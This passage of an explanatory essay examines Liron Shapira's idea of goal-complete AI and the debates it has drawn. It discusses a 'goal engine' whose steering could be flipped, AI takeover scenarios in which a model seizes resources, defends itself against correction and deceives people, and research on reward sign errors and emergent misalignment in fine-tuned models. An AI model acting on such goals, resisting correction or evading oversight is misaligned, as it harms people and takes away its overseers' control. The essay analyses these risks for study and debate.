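Shapira replied that a microcontroller gets its reliability from the same electronic parts as a special-purpose circuit, so the switch to programmable chips reduced reliability only slightly. Software can even improve reliability, because programs are often easier to get right than complicated circuits and can monitor themselves for errors. The water heater would probably have needed its fuse anyway. Shapira expected a goal-complete AI to be at least as reliable as narrow AI, which is the strong reading of the definition.

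The engineer answered that the two cases differ because a general AI has far more computing power than a given task requires and can carry its own thoughts from one moment to the next, so nobody can reconstruct why it failed. After a bus crash, the company could only give the AI more driving practice. Shapira then conceded that an unreliable component specific to goal-complete AI would break the analogy, but saw "no reason to expect" one.

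The engineer made the stronger argument in this exchange. A microcontroller is built from the same gates as a special circuit, but a trained model isn't made of parts that engineers have tested individually for the job. Its behavior comes from training, and the model is the component most likely to be unreliable. But narrow AI has the same problem, since a self-driving system also learns from data. The engineer showed that AI is less reliable than a chip, but not that a general model must be less reliable than a narrow one. A general model may even recover better from situations its developers didn't foresee.

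### The record since 2023

Nobody designed the studies below to test Shapira's prediction. A proper test would compare general and narrow systems on the same tasks at the same cost, and count how many companies use each kind.

Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad come fairly close to a direct comparison of specialized and general systems. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level with two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. In 2025, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level working in ordinary English. Google DeepMind had given its model extra training in mathematics, so it was not purely general, but it had the same underlying design as chatbots.

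Progress has also been rapid on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The projects vary widely, so this is good evidence that one system can make progress on many kinds of goals. It doesn't show that general systems are displacing narrow ones, because there was never a narrow AI for most of these projects.

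Models do worse when they have to be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Small error rates add up, as the engineer feared, but Kelly and colleagues chose questions that a leading model would be expected to pass, so the results are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use.

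Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and other tests confirm that visual skills are uneven. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that for 16% of its 2,876 visual questions, none of the eight models first tested gave a correct answer in any of three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first outright in 11 of 21 abilities but trailed another model at perceiving colors. These gaps are evidence against calling current models goal-complete, but weaker evidence against Shapira's forecast, since he used Breakout to argue that an early product's limits don't show where the technology is going.

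Mathematics is also where Pope's view has come under the most pressure. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The conjecture had never been proved, so the model can't have been repeating a known answer. But Pope had allowed that AI could learn by experiment as well as from human examples, and a computer can check each step of a proof, which gives an AI steady feedback. Pope would find it harder to explain an AI's success at running a factory or a government,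 where feedback is much slower and less certain.

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues argue that most of the work an AI agent hands to a language model is narrow and repetitive, so a small model trained for that work can do it at a fraction of the cost. They would keep large general models for the parts that need broad conversation or reasoning. This agrees with the engineer's prediction, though it is an argument about what companies should do, not evidence of what they have done.

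It also fits the history of the microwave better than Shapira's forecast does. The manufacturer installs one program on the microwave's chip, and the owner can't change it. If AI followed the same path, many products would contain a model derived from a general one, with its goal fixed at the factory. The underlying technology would converge, as Shapira expects, but most products built on it would still be narrow AI.

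## How has the idea been used in debates about AI risk, and how have opponents answered?

Shapira thinks there is a good chance that AI will kill everyone, and has used goal-completeness mainly to argue for this. But an AI isn't dangerous just because it can pursue any goal. By Shapira's own account people are goal-complete, and no single person has ever come close to wiping out the rest. To get from goal-completeness to catastrophe, the argument needs at least three more premises:

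- Some AI becomes far better than people at achieving goals.
- That AI pursues a goal that is terrible for people, either by accident or because someone gives it one.
- Nobody manages to stop it, including governments, companies and other AIs.

Most of the replies to Shapira have attacked one or more of these premises.

The argument is slightly older than the term. Shapira debated Alexander Campbell, the founder of a data company, in August 2023, four months before the LessWrong post. The episode notes for Shapira's *Gödel's Theorem Says Intelligence ≠ Power* (2025) list a chapter on "Goal-to-Action Mapping", which is roughly what a goal-complete AI does. Campbell attacked the first premise, claiming that superhuman intelligence doesn't necessarily bring vast power and that Gödel's incompleteness theorem keeps AI from getting too powerful. According to the theorem, any consistent system of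 axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. This objection is weak, because winning a war doesn't require proving every truth of arithmetic, and the theorem gives no reason to think AI's limits lie near human ability.

The Future of Life Institute's interview *Liron Shapira on Superintelligence Goals* (April 2024) has a chapter on goal-completeness, between one on why AI would develop dangerous goals and one on whose values AI should share.

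### Hanson asks what follows

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario called "foom". Shapira debated the same question with Hanson in 2024. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put the chance of doom at about 50% and said Hanson's figure was under 1%.

Shapira later published excerpts from the debate with his own analysis. He admitted that some of the arguments he added were better than the ones he had made live, and the analysis includes no answers to them from Hanson.

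During the debate, Shapira presented goal-completeness as a dimension on which machines could improve very fast. An AI that already accepts any goal can still make better plans, and he thought the plans could get much better within about a year. He compared this to transportation, where machines soon outdid anything in nature.

Hanson replied, "Assume we've got something with goal generality. Then what?" He agreed that our descendants would be vastly better at achieving goals, but asked why this wasn't "just a summary of our overall capacities". He said that transportation speed is easy to measure separately, but doubling it doesn't double the world economy. Better transportation also doesn't make it much easier to improve transportation again, so the comparison gave no reason to expect a runaway process.

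Shapira answered that rapid progress didn't require self-improvement, since a few genetic changes and a larger brain had made people far more capable than apes. He suspected that human brains would have kept growing if babies' heads hadn't needed to fit through the mother's pelvis, a limit that machines don't have. Hanson accepted that bigger brains were useful, but credited human success to culture, by which he meant the ability to see what others do, work out what is worth copying, and copy it.

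In the analysis, Shapira describes culture as brains passing notes to each other and argues that some brain still has to understand each new idea. He writes that in 1970 culture would also have seemed a good explanation of why people play chess well, since they study books and each other's games. AlphaZero later mastered chess from the rules alone.

The chess example only partly supports Shapira's case. AlphaZero didn't need human culture, but it did need to accumulate lessons from millions of games against itself. Accumulated knowledge may therefore matter as much as Hanson thinks, but a single machine may be able to accumulate it. Hanson also holds that economic growth has usually depended more on spreading inventions than on making them. Shapira argues that an invention could spread from one part of a giant AI to another in under a millisecond.

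Hanson also doubted the third premise. He said that companies already outclass any single customer at marketing and product design, but competition keeps them in check, and billions of AIs at similar levels could check each other the same way. Shapira replied that companies are only mildly superintelligent because they depend on human brains, whereas an AI could copy itself a billion times, with every copy better than the best human. This explains why an AI could be more dangerous to people than a company is, but not why one AI would get far ahead of the others, which was Hanson's question.

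They also disagreed about how to combine the premises. Hanson divided the doom scenario into seven assumptions, including that the AI improves enormously, that nobody monitors and stops it, and that no other AI opposes it. If the assumptions are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, the scenario has a probability of 1 in 128, or about 0.8%. Shapira objected that they aren't independent, since an AI that has improved enormously is also harder to stop. If, for example, the first assumption has a 50% chance and each of the other six has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the probability is about 27%. Hanson accepted the principle, but said Shapira would have to identify the underlying event that makes all seven happen together.

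Hanson planned to watch how fast AI takes over jobs as a warning sign. Shapira thought that warning would come too late, and in the later analysis compared people to a species of tiger that notices humans only when they start building factories. During the debate, Shapira had already pointed out that humans took over other animals' niches, and Hanson had answered that other species a million years ago were very poor at monitoring and coordinating. The recent jump in AI's success on freelance projects is close to the kind of sign Hanson had in mind, although it measures what AI can do in a test rather than how many jobs it has taken.

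### An engine and a steering wheel

By 2026 Shapira was making the argument in terms of a "goal engine", the part of an AI that finds ways to reach goals, as distinct from the part that sets them. He traces the idea to Max H's *Steering systems* (2023), which describes an imaginary AI with four parts:

- a set of available actions, such as everything a person can do in a web browser
- a world model, which predicts the result of each action
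- an evaluation function, which gives each state of the world a score
- a planner, which chooses the few actions worth exploring

A short program connects the parts. It scores the current state of the world and stops if the score is high enough. Otherwise the planner generates some actions, the system carries them out or predicts their results, and the process repeats from each new state.

Changing the evaluation function changes the system's goal but not its skill, because the world model and planner stay the same. Suppose the function gives a factory plan 10 points for each percent it cuts from costs and subtracts 50 points for each person it lays off. A plan that saves 10% with no layoffs scores 100, and a plan that saves 15% with 40 layoffs scores −1,850. If someone deletes the rule about layoffs, the second plan wins by 150 to 100.

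Max H argues that a system could be dangerous even if each of its parts is safe by itself. Someone might upgrade the planner, or put in a bad evaluation function "by accident or just to see what happens". A bad function is also likely to be easier to write than one that captures everything people value. *Steering systems* offers the design as an illustration, though, and doesn't predict that real AI will have such cleanly separated parts.

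Shapira illustrates this with a car. Nobody builds a Porsche that can only go to the grocery store. The engine can take the car anywhere, and the driver decides where. He argues that a chatbot's pleasant personality is a small steering component attached to a general engine, and that a small change to it could direct the engine toward something terrible.

This is a stronger claim than goal-completeness, which describes what a system can do, not how it is built. People can take up many different goals, but nobody can remove a person's goals and install new ones. An AI could likewise be goal-complete but have goals and abilities too entangled for anyone to change one without disturbing the other.

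Shapira argues for the separation on the grounds that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, must be able to deal with enemies who don't share its restrictions. It therefore has to be a completely flexible thinker, however good its own aims. This shows that the AI must be able to work out harmful plans, just as a chess player has to look for the opponent's best moves, but not that a small change would make the AI carry those plans out.

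### The flipped minus sign

Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist and entrepreneur, accepts that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, so he disagrees with Shapira about the other two premises. Israetel put the chance of doom at close to zero in Shapira's *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (2026).

Israetel pointed out that ChatGPT refuses to make pornographic pictures for him and can explain why, which suggested to him that its restrictions go fairly deep. Shapira replied that the refusals come from a tiny module that has little effect on the engine. A drunk driver can disable a car's breathalyzer without knowing how the engine works, and people already get around the restrictions on models they can download.

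Shapira then asked what would happen if OpenAI accidentally flipped one minus sign in the code for its guardrails. In Max H's design, this would make the planner search for the worst possible worlds as effectively as it had searched for the best.

Israetel answered that a superintelligence would know what people had intended and would notice the broken sign. He said that if you feel a sudden urge to hurt a child who bumps into you, you stop and wonder what is wrong with you. Shapira replied that a serial killer would stop, think about it, and go ahead.

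Shapira was right that knowledge isn't enough. A system can detect the error and still not try to correct it, because that requires the goal of doing what its developers meant, and the flipped sign may have reversed that goal too. But developers can build a separate check that compares the system's behavior with their intentions. Shapira accepted that companies might always install a working check before releasing a powerful AI. He claimed only that a single failure would be catastrophic.

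A small accident of this kind has already happened. *Fine-Tuning GPT-2 from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward while OpenAI was training a language model on human ratings. The model learned to write sexually explicit text, which the raters had scored very low, but its English remained fluent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The episode shows that a sign error can redirect a model without making it incompetent, but it doesn't show what a superintelligence would do, because GPT-2 was far too weak to recognize the mistake.

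Israetel also objected that if someone can turn an AI bad so easily, people can use the same weakness to regain control. Shapira answered that by the time anyone noticed, the AI might already be running and have seized resources, and that it would defend itself.

On the third premise, Shapira argued that "it only takes one" superhuman goal engine with faulty steering. Israetel replied that one evil copy of Grok would have to fight every copy of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and that defenders of computer networks have so far kept the internet working. Shapira thought this record was a poor guide, because the best hackers have always been human, and most of them preferred well-paid work to the risk of prison. An AI could also attack by deceiving people over the phone, which network security would not prevent.

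But Shapira was slightly optimistic that defense would beat attack on the internet, and told Israetel more than once that he might be right. This concession is significant because one bad AI is enough only if the others can't contain it, and the goal engine doesn't help to show that they can't.

### Misuse or inner alignment?

A caller named Williawa made a different criticism during a livestream on May 22, 2026, *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*. Williawa put the chance of doom at about 50%, much as Shapira does, but called the goal engine a bad argument for it. To Williawa, it sounded like an argument about misuse, in which terrorists get hold of an AI and replace its goal. Yudkowsky's main worry is inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained AI to pursue the goal its training was meant to give it. If developers solve that problem, Williawa argued, the first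 superintelligence will be on their side and can stop the terrorists.

Shapira conceded that the goal engine argument rarely persuades anyone, as several people had told him. He also granted that it may be irrelevant if one company aligns its AI and wins the race. But he still found the argument convincing, as he had when he first read "Steering Systems". He said things could go wrong in so many ways that he had trouble choosing which to emphasize.

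Williawa's criticism applies to goal-completeness too. Shapira's definition describes an AI that takes a goal as input and pursues it. If inner alignment fails, the AI pursues something else, so even a very capable AI would not be goal-complete in the original sense. The definition is better suited to a disaster in which someone gives the AI a bad goal than to one in which the AI never adopts the goal it was given. *Steering systems* covers both cases, since Max H allows that the planner or the world model might develop aims of its own.

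Goal engines had been prominent earlier, in Shapira's February debate with the blogger Matthew Adelstein. According to the debate's notes, Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), Shapira compared goal engines to nuclear cores wrapped in friendly personalities. Adelstein thought AI would probably remain compliant, because training on human feedback has worked well so far. They also discussed whether anyone could isolate the "goal-to-action" module, a phrase that goes back to the Campbell debate.

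On June 6, two weeks after Williawa's call, Shapira debated audience members at the LessOnline conference without using the phrase "goal engine". In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity* (2026), he instead defends three claims: godlike superintelligence is coming soon, developers won't align the first superintelligences, and even aligned ones would lead to a deadly conflict. For the second claim, he compares AI to a student who finds ways to cheat on a test, which is much closer to Williawa's concern.

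Shapira still relied on the underlying idea when one challenger argued that more intelligent beings value life more. He replied that an AI could steer toward any condition, even the death of all humans. This is a version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had called the thesis "very dishonest and misleading" in May, in Shapira's *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*. Goertzel thinks a superintelligence may well converge on compassionate values, but admits he hasn't managed to convince himself of it.

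Other challengers at LessOnline also raised the case of a first aligned AI, and one argued that a lead of a month or two would give it time to prevent all the conflicts Shapira feared. Shapira agreed this could work, but he thought a one-month lead was too short to be safe and wasn't sure whether leads would grow or shrink. His third claim therefore depends on several rival superintelligences existing at once, a situation that Hanson and Israetel expect to protect people.

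### Do goals and ability come apart in current models?

Unlike the orthogonality thesis, which is about which minds are possible, the goal engine is a claim about how real AI works, so experiments on current models can bear on it. The researchers in the example below did not set out to test this claim, so the relevance of their results to Shapira's argument is an inference.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful advice on subjects unrelated to code and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class.

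This partly supports Shapira, since 6,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with the model's original training, were enough to change what it seemed to aim at. But the change spread far beyond the behavior that Betley and colleagues had trained, so the training did not give them the control over direction that a steering wheel gives a driver.

The experiment suggests that a model's aims can shift more easily than developers can set them. That makes it more plausible that a model could end up with a bad goal by accident, but it fits Williawa's worry about inner alignment better than Shapira's picture of a driver who can point the engine anywhere.
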